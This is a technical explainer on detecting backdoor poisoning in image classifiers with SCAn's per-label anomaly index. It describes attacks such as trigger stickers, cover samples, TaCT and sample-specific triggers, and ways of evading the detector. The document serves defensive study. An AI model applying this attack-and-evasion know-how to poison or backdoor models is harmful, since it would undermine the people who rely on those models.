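# Detecting Poisoned Training Data with Per-Label Anomaly Indices, and the Limits of a Fixed Threshold

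## Backdoor poisoning, labels and poison ratios

Backdoor poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds altered samples to the data so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a pattern the attacker picked, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. The attacker needs only a way to contribute data, not access to the training process, so anyone who buys or crowdsources labelled data is at risk.

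One family of detectors looks for such poison by computing one number for each label and checking whether any label stands out. The usual example is SCAn, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, which Tang, Wang and colleagues built for image classifiers in *Demon in the Variant* (2019). SCAn scores how much better two groups fit a label's samples than one group does, and flags a label whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. Whether it catches a given attack depends a good deal on how much poison the attacker used. The two common measures of that amount can differ by a factor of more than sixty for the same attack.

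### An attack on a traffic-sign classifier

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) studies an attack in which the attacker pastes an image of a small sticky note onto photographs of stop signs, labels them "speed limit" and adds them to the training set. The trained model still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it labels a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit.

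Here the note is the trigger. "Stop sign" is the source label, the true class of the sample before the attacker altered it. "Speed limit" is the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger. A sample's observed label is the label it carries in the dataset, right or wrong. The doctored stop signs have the observed label "speed limit", which is the only label the defender sees.

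In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples. A clean-label attacker keeps the labels and alters images that already belong to the target class, for instance by laying a faint wave pattern over them, so a person who compares image with label finds nothing wrong. The source and target labels of these training samples are the same, but the attacker can still put the pattern on images of other classes once the model is in use.

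The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the target label. Some attacks use a source-agnostic (or universal) trigger, which works on inputs of any class, so any triggered input counts toward this rate. Others use a source-specific (or partial) trigger, which works only on inputs from classes that the attacker picked.

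Unless the attacker prevents it, a backdoor trigger tends to become universal, meaning that it works on images from any class. Tang and colleagues poisoned GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, using 200 images from one source class, or 0.5% of the training set. The model assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes, because it had learned that the trigger was enough regardless of the source class.

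To prevent this, attackers add cover samples, which carry the trigger but come from classes other than the source and keep their correct labels. The model then learns that the trigger doesn't change the label of images outside the source class. When Tang and colleagues combined 2% attack images with cover images amounting to 0.1% of the training set, the misclassification rate outside the source class was 12.1%. With 1% cover images it fell to 4.7%, and the attack still succeeded on 98% of triggered source images. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues labeled airplanes as automobiles, using 1% poison and 2% cover samples. Their model classified 96.5% of triggered airplanes as automobiles, but only 2.29% of triggered images from other classes.

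### Why poisoned samples may form a second group

A neural network computes its answer in layers. The representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces at a late layer, usually the penultimate one. The final layer turns this vector into a score for each class. The network can give two images the same label even if their representations are quite different.

Chen and colleagues explain why this should happen under a poisoned label. The network assigns an ordinary speed-limit sign to its class because of features that speed-limit signs share, but it assigns the doctored stop sign to that class because of stop-sign features together with the note. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) add in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that the trigger by itself is strong evidence for the target label, so training tends to amplify it, which separates the poisoned inputs from the clean ones.

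This is intuition, not proof, but some measurements support it. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and split each class in two with k-means, a standard clustering method. The split separated poisoned from clean images with 58.6% accuracy on the raw pixels and 99.97% on the activations of the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues found that even very small triggers leave a trace. Adding a single brown pixel to pictures of cars labeled "cat" raised the leading singular value of that label's representations (a measure of their spread in the direction where they vary most) from 1,017 to 1,884.

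The second group is not always so easy to find. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), subtle triggers can leave poisoned and clean representations poorly separated. Its example is also a single pixel on CIFAR-10, the image set that Tran and colleagues used, so trigger size alone does not determine how well the groups separate. Cover samples make the second group harder to find. When Tang and colleagues plotted the two directions of greatest variation, the clean and poisoned samples of a source-specific attack overlapped, while those of a source-agnostic attack were separate. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide a gap in the other several hundred dimensions, and SCAn did detect these attacks, so some separation must have remained.

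Both 2018 papers use the second group to detect poisoning, examining one label at a time. Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, splits each label's activations into two clusters and checks whether the split suggests poisoning. Tran and colleagues' method, spectral signatures, ranks a label's samples by how far they lie from the mean along the direction of greatest variation, and removes the highest-ranked ones. Researchers still use and adjust it, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which concerns models of program code. Unlike both methods, SCAn uses all labels together to learn how samples normally vary within a class.

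### Dataset, label and sample

A detector can be designed to determine whether a dataset contains poison, which label the poisoned samples carry, or which samples are poisoned. A detector that does one of these well may still fail at the others. Gao and colleagues' tests of their own detector, Telltale, provide an example. Telltale clusters samples by how the model's loss on them changes during training. When they replaced its clustering step with k-means and fixed the number of clusters at two, it caught 97.12% of the poisoned samples in a poisoned dataset. However, it also flagged as many as 50.97% of the samples in a clean dataset, because a method that always forms two groups cannot report that there is no poison.

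SCAn computes one index for each observed label and classifies the dataset as contaminated if any index exceeds the threshold. The two-group fit also provisionally sorts the flagged label's samples.

The flagged label is the target label, even though the poisoned images come from the source label. In the traffic-sign case, the doctored images began as stop signs, but "speed limit" has the high index because that class now contains two kinds of image. The images still labeled "stop sign" are genuine and form one group. To find the source label, Chen and colleagues remove the suspicious cluster, retrain the model without it, and classify the removed images with the new model. For poisoned digit classes, 90% to 98% of these images were assigned to the source class, compared with only 45% for the speed-limit class.

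Two rates measure a detector's performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. The items may be labels or samples, and the rates mean different things in the two cases. If one of CIFAR-10's ten labels is poisoned, a single false alarm among the nine clean labels gives a label-level FPR of 11%. If 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned, even a sample-level FPR of 1% means that the detector wrongly flags 495 clean images, nearly as many as there are poisoned ones. Tang and colleagues count labels when they test SCAn on a whole dataset and count images when the images arrive one by one.

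Many detectors, including SCAn, also need a clean reference set, a small number of samples that the defender trusts to be free of poison. SCAn uses it to estimate how representations vary within a class. Tang and colleagues mostly used a reference set between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow 30 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for a dataset with 200 classes. Gao and colleagues object that companies that collect data from outside contributors often have no such set. Activation clustering and spectral signatures don't need a clean set, although Chen and colleagues concede that trusted data would help set one of their cut-offs.

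### Two ways to state the amount of poison

The poison ratio is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples. The within-label fraction, written π, is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of samples with the target label. Cover samples do not count as poisoned in either measure, and Yang and colleagues likewise state the cover rate separately.

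Let $\rho$ be the poison ratio, and let $s$ be the number of clean samples under the target label as a share of the whole training set. For relabelled poison, which joins the clean samples already under that label,

$$\pi = \frac{\rho}{s + \rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{s\,\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

In a dataset with $K$ classes of equal size, $s$ is $1/K$ and the fraction becomes $\pi = K\rho/(1 + K\rho)$. While $K\rho$ is small, π is therefore roughly the poison ratio times the number of classes. (This takes the attacker to relabel images already in the dataset. If the attacker adds new ones, the total grows a little, and 500 images added to 50,000 make 0.99% instead of 1%.)

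CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). At a poison ratio of 1%, 500 relabelled images join the 5,000 clean ones in the target class, so π is 500/5,500, or about 9%. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes of 500 (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*). The same ratio there adds 1,000 relabelled images to the target class's 500 clean ones, so π is about 67%. The table gives π for other ratios and for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes.

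| Poison ratio (relabelled poison) | π on CIFAR-10 | π on CIFAR-100 | π on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 90.9% |

When poisoned images make up 67% of a label, they outnumber the clean ones two to one. Activation clustering can treat the smaller cluster as the poisoned one, assuming that the attacker controls less than half of a label. On Tiny ImageNet at a 1% poison ratio, that rule would remove the clean images and keep the poisoned ones. A detector that only checks whether a label contains two groups avoids this problem.

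The formula is simpler for clean-label poison, because the poisoned samples already had the target label. With classes of equal size, π is $K\rho$. Yang and colleagues report both figures for clean-label attacks, and on CIFAR-10 their 1% ratio corresponds to 10% of the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, a clean-label attack on one target cannot exceed a ratio of 0.5%, because every image in the class is then poisoned.

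How easily a method that works within a label can detect the second group depends more on π than on the poison ratio. Tran and colleagues prove a version of this for spectral signatures. If the poisoned share of a label, $\varepsilon$, is below one half and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, their method can separate the groups when the squared distance between the two means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This threshold corresponds to a distance of about 8σ at a share of 9% and about 24σ at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the best constant, so real attacks may well be detectable at smaller distances, though a smaller share still calls for a wider gap.

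Papers do not always state which measure they use, and some use a third. Tran and colleagues describe 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 as 5% of a label, dividing by the label's 5,000 clean images alone; π is 4.8% and the poison ratio is about 0.5%. Chen and colleagues report 10% poison in a set of film reviews, where the poisoned cluster holds 479 of the label's 5,277 reviews, or 9.1%. These differences are small, but unequal class sizes can produce much larger ones, even within one dataset. Gao and colleagues count between 250 and 2,250 training images per class in GTSRB. The 800 attack images that Tang and colleagues used on that dataset, a poison ratio of 2%, would make up 76% of the smallest class if the attacker targeted that class, or 26% of the largest if the attacker targeted that one.

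## How SCAn computes a contamination statistic for each label

Tang and colleagues devised the attack behind those 800 images, and it explains much of SCAn's design. They call it TaCT, the targeted contamination attack. It is source-specific and uses cover samples, but needs very few of them. Even when cover samples made up only 0.1% of GTSRB's training set, the model assigned the target label to 97.0% of triggered source images, compared with 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

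Earlier detectors mostly fail against TaCT. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 GTSRB models, 32 for each of the 43 possible target labels, with 1% cover images. Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest pattern that sends every image to a given label, flagged only 89 of the 1,376 target labels, along with 3,096 clean ones. Activation clustering could catch 95% of target labels with no false alarms when the trigger was source-agnostic. To catch the same share under TaCT, it had to flag 77.5% of clean labels, while SCAn had to flag only 0.15%.

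### From images to representations

SCAn runs after training and takes as input the trained model, the training images with their observed labels, and the clean reference set. The defender passes both sets of images through the model and keeps their representations from the penultimate layer. In the network that Tang and colleagues used for GTSRB, this layer has 512 units, so each image becomes a vector of 512 numbers.

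SCAn uses the model trained on the suspect data, which is usually the only one the defender has. If the attack worked, this model has learned the trigger, and its representations reflect that. When Tang and colleagues poisoned one label with images from two source classes, without cover samples, the infected model's representations of the two kinds of poisoned image partly overlapped and were separate from those of the clean images. Poisoned images from several classes may therefore still look like a single second group.

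### Identity and variation

SCAn treats each representation as a sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon .$$

All images of class $t$ share the identity $\mu_t$, but the variation $\varepsilon$ differs from image to image. In face recognition, the identity would include a person's eye color and the shape of their features, and the variation would include pose and expression.

This assumes that the two parts exist and are independent of each other, and that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution for every class. Tang and colleagues call the second assumption universal variation. It is plausible for traffic signs, since cameras photograph stop signs and speed-limit signs from similar angles and in similar light. It is less obvious for general objects, because a ship and a cat do not vary in the same ways. SCAn nevertheless worked on CIFAR-10 and on ILSVRC2012, a set of 1.28 million photographs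 of general objects, so the assumption apparently need not hold exactly.

SCAn also assumes that both parts follow normal distributions centered on zero, so it has to subtract the overall average from each representation. The covariance matrix $S_\mu$ describes how far the class identities spread in each direction, and $S_\varepsilon$ describes how far the images of one class spread around their identity. The defender observes only the sums of the two parts and has to estimate both matrices.

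Expectation-maximisation estimates the covariance matrices $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$ from the clean reference set by alternating between two steps. The E-step treats the current estimates as correct and computes the most plausible identity for each class, which leaves a variation vector for each image. The M-step treats those identities and variations as correct and recomputes the two matrices from them. The algorithm repeats both steps until the matrices converge, and SCAn uses the final matrices in its later calculations.

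The most plausible identity is close to the average of the class's representations, but not equal to it. For a class with $m$ images and average $\bar r$, the formula in Tang and colleagues' appendix reduces to

$$\hat\mu = S_\mu \left(S_\mu + \tfrac{1}{m} S_\varepsilon\right)^{-1} \bar r .$$

In one dimension, with $S_\mu = 9$ and $S_\varepsilon = 4$, four images that average 3 give an estimate of 2.7. The estimate is closer to zero than the average is because random variation among images still affects an average of four. With 400 images and the same average, the estimate would be 2.997.

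With many dimensions, the pull toward zero is strongest in directions where the classes hardly differ. The ten class identities of CIFAR-10 can differ in at most nine directions, so on a literal reading of the formula, only the part of a poison-caused shift along those directions changes the estimated identity. The formula ignores the rest of the shift, even if it would have been easy to see.

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) dispute the assumption of normality. They applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to a network's features. This test checks whether numbers could plausibly come from a normal distribution, and it rejected normality at the 95% level for about 60% of the features. This is not surprising, because the penultimate layer of the GTSRB network replaces negative values with zero, so none of its units can follow a normal distribution exactly.

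It is less clear how much this harms detection. SCAn can compute its statistic from means and $S_\varepsilon$ whatever the shape of the distribution, but if the distribution is not normal, the statistic is no longer strictly a ratio of probabilities. However, SCAn compares labels with each other, so if all clean labels depart from normality in about the same way, their values shift together and a poisoned label can still stand out. Departures from normality matter more if they differ between clean labels. On MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset, Tang and colleagues noticed that the labels of people photographed both as babies and as adults had higher anomaly indices than other clean labels. These labels contain two kinds of image although nobody poisoned them, and their indices stayed well below those of the infected labels.

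### Why the spread should come from other labels

Suppose the clean images of every class vary in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first, which might reflect lighting, and 1 in the second. An attacker poisons 20% of the images in one label, and the poison shifts those images by 5 in the second direction.

Ordinary two-way clustering divides this label's images to reduce the squared distance between each image and the center of its group. Splitting them into bright and dark images reduces that distance by about 64 per image, while separating poisoned images from clean ones reduces it by only 4. The clustering will therefore group the images by lighting and fail to isolate the poisoned ones.

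SCAn measures distance in each direction relative to the spread of clean images in that direction. Splitting the images by lighting now reduces the squared distance to the group means by only about 0.64 per image, while separating poisoned images from clean ones still reduces it by 4, so SCAn splits the images by poison instead of lighting.

The defender could try to estimate the spread from the suspect label alone, but the poison would inflate that estimate and make its own shift look more normal. The shift of 5 raises the label's variance in the second direction from 1 to 5, so the shift looks like 2.2 standard deviations instead of 5. The saving from the correct cut falls to 0.8, barely more than the 0.64 from cutting clean images by lighting. The poison has much less influence on an estimate that draws on every label, and none on one that uses only clean images.

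Pooling also solves a sample-size problem. SCAn uses the inverse of $S_\varepsilon$, and in 512 dimensions an estimated covariance matrix has no inverse unless it is computed from more than 512 images. The smallest GTSRB class has only about 250, according to Gao and colleagues. MegaFace has 647,608 classes and about 4 million images, or roughly six per class, which is too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for each class. Universal variation lets the defender combine these small samples into one estimate.

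### How much clean data this takes

Tang and colleagues used 10% of the dataset as the clean reference set in their main experiments and 1,000 clean images in their comparisons with other detectors. They then shrank the clean set while keeping the attack at 2% attack images and 1% cover images. SCAn could still distinguish the target label from the others with a clean set equal to 0.3% of the dataset.

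On a small dataset such as GTSRB, 0.3% would be about 118 images, fewer than three per class and far fewer than the 512 dimensions. $S_\varepsilon$ would then have no ordinary inverse. A program would have to adjust the matrix or use a substitute for the inverse, and the method it used could affect the result.

The reference set does not have to be perfectly clean. Tang and colleagues replaced between 1% and 25% of each class in it with contaminated images, and SCAn remained effective up to 17%, so a defender who checks images by eye can probably miss a few. Contaminated images make $S_\varepsilon$ larger in the direction of the poison, which shrinks the apparent gap between the groups, but at these attack strengths the remaining gap was evidently large enough for detection.

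SCAn needs more clean data when the attacker poisons many labels at once. With a reference set of 1%, it began to miss infected labels once there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. With 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of GTSRB's 43 labels. All these tests used fairly high poison ratios, so they do not establish that 0.3% of clean data would be enough for an attack with a lower ratio, where a small error in $S_\varepsilon$ could matter more.

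An attacker who knew $S_\varepsilon$ could try to design a trigger that evades detection. To test how realistic this is, Tang and colleagues trained 100 GTSRB models that differed only in their random starting values and compared the matrices of all 4,950 pairs. The typical distance between two matrices was about as large as the matrices themselves, so an attacker who trains a substitute model learns little about the entries of the defender's matrix. This comparison may overstate the attacker's difficulty, because hidden units have no fixed order, and two networks that represent images in much the same way can have very different-looking matrices if their units are ordered differently.

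They also tried a direct attack, adjusting a trigger step by step to lower the target label's anomaly index. Each step required poisoning the data, retraining the model and running SCAn again. After 10,000 steps, which took a month on two graphics processors, the index had not fallen meaningfully.

### Splitting a label into two groups

SCAn then takes each label separately and divides its samples into two groups, using their representations and the matrices $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$. It does this for every label because it has not yet identified which ones are poisoned.

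If the defender knew which samples were poisoned, finding the best boundary would be a standard problem. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction along which the two group means lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. When both groups have the covariance $S_\varepsilon$, which Tang and colleagues take from the assumption of universal variation, that direction is

$$v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

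The defender doesn't know the groups, so SCAn guesses them and improves the guess:

1. Assign each sample to group 1 or group 2 at random.
2. Estimate the two identities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ from the samples now in each group.
3. Compute the direction $v$.
4. Project every sample onto $v$ and reassign it according to which side of the midpoint between the two means it falls on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop changing.

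The midpoint corresponds to a cut-off of $\tfrac12(\mu_1^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_1 - \mu_2^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_2)$ on the projected value. Since $v$ points from $\mu_2$ toward $\mu_1$, samples above the cut-off should go into group 1. The paper reverses the inequality, apparently by mistake, and so puts the samples near $\mu_1$ into group 2. A program that followed the printed version would find the same two groups but swap their names on every pass. This is harmless as long as the program recomputes the means before using them.

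A one-dimensional example shows the procedure at work. Let $S_\varepsilon = 1$, and let a label contain eight clean samples,

−1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2,

and two poisoned ones, 3.7 and 4.3. The clean samples average 0 and the poisoned samples average 4. Suppose that the random start puts one poisoned sample into each group. For simplicity, the example uses plain averages for the identities.

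| Pass | Samples in group 2 | Mean of group 1 | Mean of group 2 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8, −0.1, 0.4, 1.2, 4.3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.9, 1.2, 3.7, 4.3 | −0.35 | 2.53 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.2, 3.7, 4.3 | −0.17 | 3.07 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 3.7, 4.3 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At the start, the two means are almost equal because the groups are random. But group 2 has a slightly higher mean, so the first reassignment gives it all the high values. This raises its mean further, and the midpoint rises too, until the last clean sample has left the group. No sample lies between 1.45 and 2.00, so the next pass changes nothing and the procedure stops.

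The split does not show which group is poisoned. In the version of SCAn that checks images as they arrive, Tang and colleagues treat the group with fewer images from the clean reference set as suspicious. This avoids assuming that poisoned images are always the minority in a label, and the figures for Tiny ImageNet show that they may not be.

This step requires the two groups to have different means. If poisoned samples have the same mean as the clean ones and differ only in their spread, the means give no direction for $v$. Ma and colleagues argue that sample-specific triggers come close to this case. In the attack they tested, a second network produces a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

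The effect on SCAn was large. With ordinary universal triggers on GTSRB, it had a recall of 95.9%, or 165 of 172 target labels, and only 6 false alarms. With sample-specific triggers its recall was 44.2%, or 19 of 43, with 41 false alarms. On CIFAR-10 it found 4 of 10 target labels with sample-specific triggers, compared with 37 of 40 before. (The counts of labels here follow from the recall and precision that Ma and colleagues report.)

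Too little poisoned data can't explain this, because the attack placed a matching trigger on about one training image in ten. Ma and colleagues plotted the target label's representations for CIFAR-10 and found that clean and poisoned samples overlapped along the two main directions. They also attribute this to the assumption that both groups have the same covariance, but their results don't distinguish between the two causes.

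However, the attacker in this test is stronger than the one SCAn was designed for. The network that makes the triggers is trained together with the classifier, so the attacker must control training, whereas an attacker using TaCT only needs to be able to contribute images.

### The statistic J

The last step compares two descriptions of the label. Under the null hypothesis, all of its samples come from one normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$. Under the alternative, they come from two normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The covariance is $S_\varepsilon$ in every case. SCAn takes the probability of the samples under each description, forms the ratio, and defines the contamination statistic $J_t$ as twice its logarithm. Because the covariance is the same throughout, most terms cancel and leave

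$$J_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[(r_i-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r_i-\mu_t) - (r_i-\mu_{c_i})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{c_i})\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of samples with the label and $c_i$ is the group that the split gave to sample $i$. Each term in the bracket is a squared distance in units of the normal within-class spread. The first is the sample's distance from the mean of the whole label, and the second is its distance from the mean of its own group. $J$ adds up how much closer the samples are to their group's mean than to the common one.

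In the example, the mean of all ten samples is 0.8. The poisoned sample at 4.3 is 3.5 from that mean and 0.3 from the mean of its own group, so it contributes 3.5² − 0.3² = 12.16. The other poisoned sample contributes 8.32. Together they contribute 20.48 of the total $J = 25.6$, and the eight clean samples contribute the remaining 5.12. Some clean samples have negative contributions, which count against the split. For example, the one at 1.2 is closer to 0.8 than to its group mean of 0, so it contributes −1.28.

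Even a clean label has a nonzero $J$. Suppose ten samples from a single group lie at ±0.1, ±0.4, ±0.7, ±1.0 and ±1.5. The procedure still has to split them and can do so at zero, which gives two groups with means of −0.74 and 0.74 and a $J$ of 5.5. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, since the procedure can choose groups that suit them. Because a value of $J$ means little by itself, SCAn compares each label's value with those of the other labels, using the anomaly index J* and its threshold of e².

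With only two labels, each label's $J$ can be compared with only one other, so Tang and colleagues looked at $J$ directly in one such case. Their attack changed pictures of dogs so that their representations moved toward those of fish, while the pictures still looked like dogs and kept the dog label. After they added 70 of these to the dog pictures, the $J$ for dogs was far above the $J$ for fish.

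### Sum or average

In the paper, $J$ is a sum over samples that is not divided by $n$, so a label with more images tends to have a larger $J$ even when it is clean. In one dimension, splitting a large clean group in half gives a $J$ of about 0.64 per image. At that rate, a clean class of 250 images, roughly the smallest in GTSRB, would score about 160, and a clean class of 2,250 images, roughly the largest, would score about 1,430.

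Suppose the class of 250 is poisoned in the same proportions as in the worked example, which gives 2.56 per image. Its $J$ is 640, less than half that of the large clean class. If the program divides by $n$, the poisoned label is clearly higher, at 2.56 against 0.64. When all classes start at the same size, dividing barely changes the comparison between labels. Every value shrinks by the same factor, except that the poisoned label's value shrinks slightly more if the attacker added relabelled images to that class.

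Dividing $J$ by the number of images can also make small clean classes look suspicious. If the group means are plain averages, even a random split of a clean label in 512 dimensions produces a $J$ of about 512, because the two averages differ by chance in every direction. That is about 2 per image in a class of 250 but only 0.2 in a class of 2,250. Shrinking the estimated identities toward zero reduces this effect by an amount that depends on $S_\mu$.

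On GTSRB, where class sizes are very unequal, Tang and colleagues report that the target label's index exceeded those of clean labels by orders of magnitude. We can't tell from this result whether their program divides by class size, because a poisoned label stands out under either definition if its two groups lie far enough apart. The choice would matter more for a weak attack on a small class, where a sum could rank the poisoned label below clean labels simply because they have more samples.

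SCAn has several implementations. Ma and colleagues adapted the original MATLAB version using TensorFlow Probability, a Python library for statistical models. Another version is in BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defenses. The documentation for BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.scan* lists the same main steps as the paper, from representations to the likelihood-ratio test, and users can choose the layer and the number of clean samples. It gives no formula for $J$, so it is unclear whether that version uses a sum or an average. Anyone comparing SCAn results on datasets with unequal classes should check the code for this and for how it handles an $S_\varepsilon$ that has no inverse, because two implementations could rank the same labels differently.

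## The anomaly index and the fixed threshold

SCAn converts $J$ into the anomaly index in two steps. It first rescales the label's value,

$$\bar J_t = \frac{J_t - k}{\sqrt{2k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of extra free parameters in the two-group description. It then computes the anomaly index,

$$J^*_t = \frac{|\bar J_t - \mathrm{median}(\bar J)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(\bar J)} .$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the labels' distances from their median. Tang and colleagues report a label as contaminated when $J^*$ exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.389.

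### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has ten labels and $k$ is 512, so $\sqrt{2k}$ is 32. The $J$ values in this table are invented, and only label 10 contains poison.

| Label | $J$ | $\bar J$ | Distance from median | $J^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,152 | 82.5 | 2.75 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 3,184 | 83.5 | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 84.0 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3,216 | 84.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3,232 | 85.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
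| 6 | 3,248 | 85.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 3,264 | 86.0 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 3,280 | 86.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 3,312 | 87.5 | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 3,776 | 102.0 | 16.75 | 9.04 |

The median of $\bar J$ is 85.25 and the MAD is 1.25, so the denominator is 1.85. Label 10 is 16.75 above the median, which gives it an index of 16.75/1.85 = 9.04, and SCAn reports it. Its $J$ is only about 17% above the median, but its index is high because the values for the other nine labels are close together. If those values were twice as far from the median, label 10 would have the same $J$ but an index of only 4.5, and SCAn would miss it.

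The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the scale of a standard deviation. Half of all values from a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so the MAD of a large sample is about 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1.4826 is 1/0.6745. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, write the factor as $1/\Phi^{-1}(3/4)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If there were many clean labels and their values were normally distributed, $J^*$ would be the number of standard deviations from the center.

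The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work badly here because the poisoned label inflates both. Label 10 lies only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean of the ten values. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) explains that such scores have a finite upper bound in a small sample. With ten values, the bound is 2.85, however extreme the outlier. A threshold of $e^2$ on this scale could never flag any label in a dataset with fewer than 57 labels.

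Because the formula takes an absolute value, a program that follows it literally would flag labels whose $J$ is abnormally small as well as those whose $J$ is abnormally large. Poison raises $J$, and Tang and colleagues describe their aim as finding abnormally large values, so a defender should check which side of the median a flagged label is on.

### Neural Cleanse and the threshold of 2

SCAn's index follows the one in *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. Their method finds the smallest trigger it can for each label, measures its size, and computes the same index from these sizes, including the factor 1.4826. A backdoor lets an unusually small trigger produce its target label, so the method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

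Wang, Yao and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that the label has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, assuming a normal distribution. In their tests, all six infected models had an index above 3, and all six matching clean models stayed below 2. In four of the infected models, the method flagged only the infected label. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it also flagged 23 clean ones. That is close to the 29 expected under a normal distribution, where 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean.

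*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) applies the 95% to whole models, stating that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. This doesn't follow. If the trigger sizes of 43 clean labels were independent normal values, 63% of clean models would have at least one label more than two standard deviations below the mean. The six clean models did better than this, so real trigger sizes may have a shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. Either way, the probability that a model contains a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are, which the index doesn't measure.

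The method fails against TaCT because the underlying statistic is uninformative. At this threshold, it flagged 6.5% of target labels and 5.4% of clean ones. About 5% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the method flagged target labels at little more than the rate expected by chance.

Tang and colleagues kept the formula but raised the threshold from 2 to $e^2$. They don't explain the choice, but they plot the natural logarithm of $J^*$, and the threshold on that scale is 2, so they may have chosen it partly for convenience.

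Newer detectors still compare labels in this way. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which looks for backdoors in models that match images with text, computes one score per class, standardizes the scores using their mean and standard deviation, and reports a backdoor if the highest standardized score is at least 2. When labeled examples are available, it recommends using a calibrated threshold instead of this default, and reusing that threshold only for runs with the same number of classes. Yang and colleagues likewise use a class-level cutoff to decide which classes to inspect further.

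### Why the chi-squared calibration has no effect

The first step, which turns $J$ into $\bar J$, is based on Wilks' theorem, which applies to statistics that, like $J$, are twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the simpler description is true and certain conditions hold, such a statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Its degrees of freedom, $k$, are the number of extra parameters in the richer description. A chi-squared variable has mean $k$ and variance $2k$ and is close to normal when $k$ is large. On this reasoning, $\bar J$ for a clean label would be roughly standard normal.

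If that were true, SCAn would not need to compare labels at all. In the example, the lowest $\bar J$ is 82.5, which would be overwhelming evidence of contamination in every label. The index ignores this. Subtracting $k$ moves every label's value by the same amount, and dividing by $\sqrt{2k}$ shrinks every distance by the same factor. Both operations cancel, leaving

$$J^*_t = \frac{|J_t - \mathrm{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(J)} .$$

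For label 10, this is 536/(1.4826 × 40), or 9.04 as before. Any other value of $k$ would give the same answer, as long as the program used it for every label. Tang and colleagues write that $k$ may be as large as tens of thousands, although splitting one 512-dimensional mean into two adds only 512 parameters. If the program also counted each sample's group assignment as a parameter, $k$ would depend on the number of samples with that label and would no longer cancel.

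The cancellation is fortunate because Wilks' theorem does not apply to a test of one group against two. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) lists the theorem's conditions, including that different parameter values give different distributions and that the true value lies inside the allowed range, not on its edge.

A mixture of two groups violates both conditions. Let $p$ be the share of samples in the second group. If there is only one group, $p = 0$ describes the data correctly, but zero is at the edge of the range of $p$, and the mean of the empty second group can take any value. Two groups with identical means describe the data equally well, and then $p$ can take any value. The proof of Wilks' theorem approximates the likelihood near a single true parameter value, which does not exist here.

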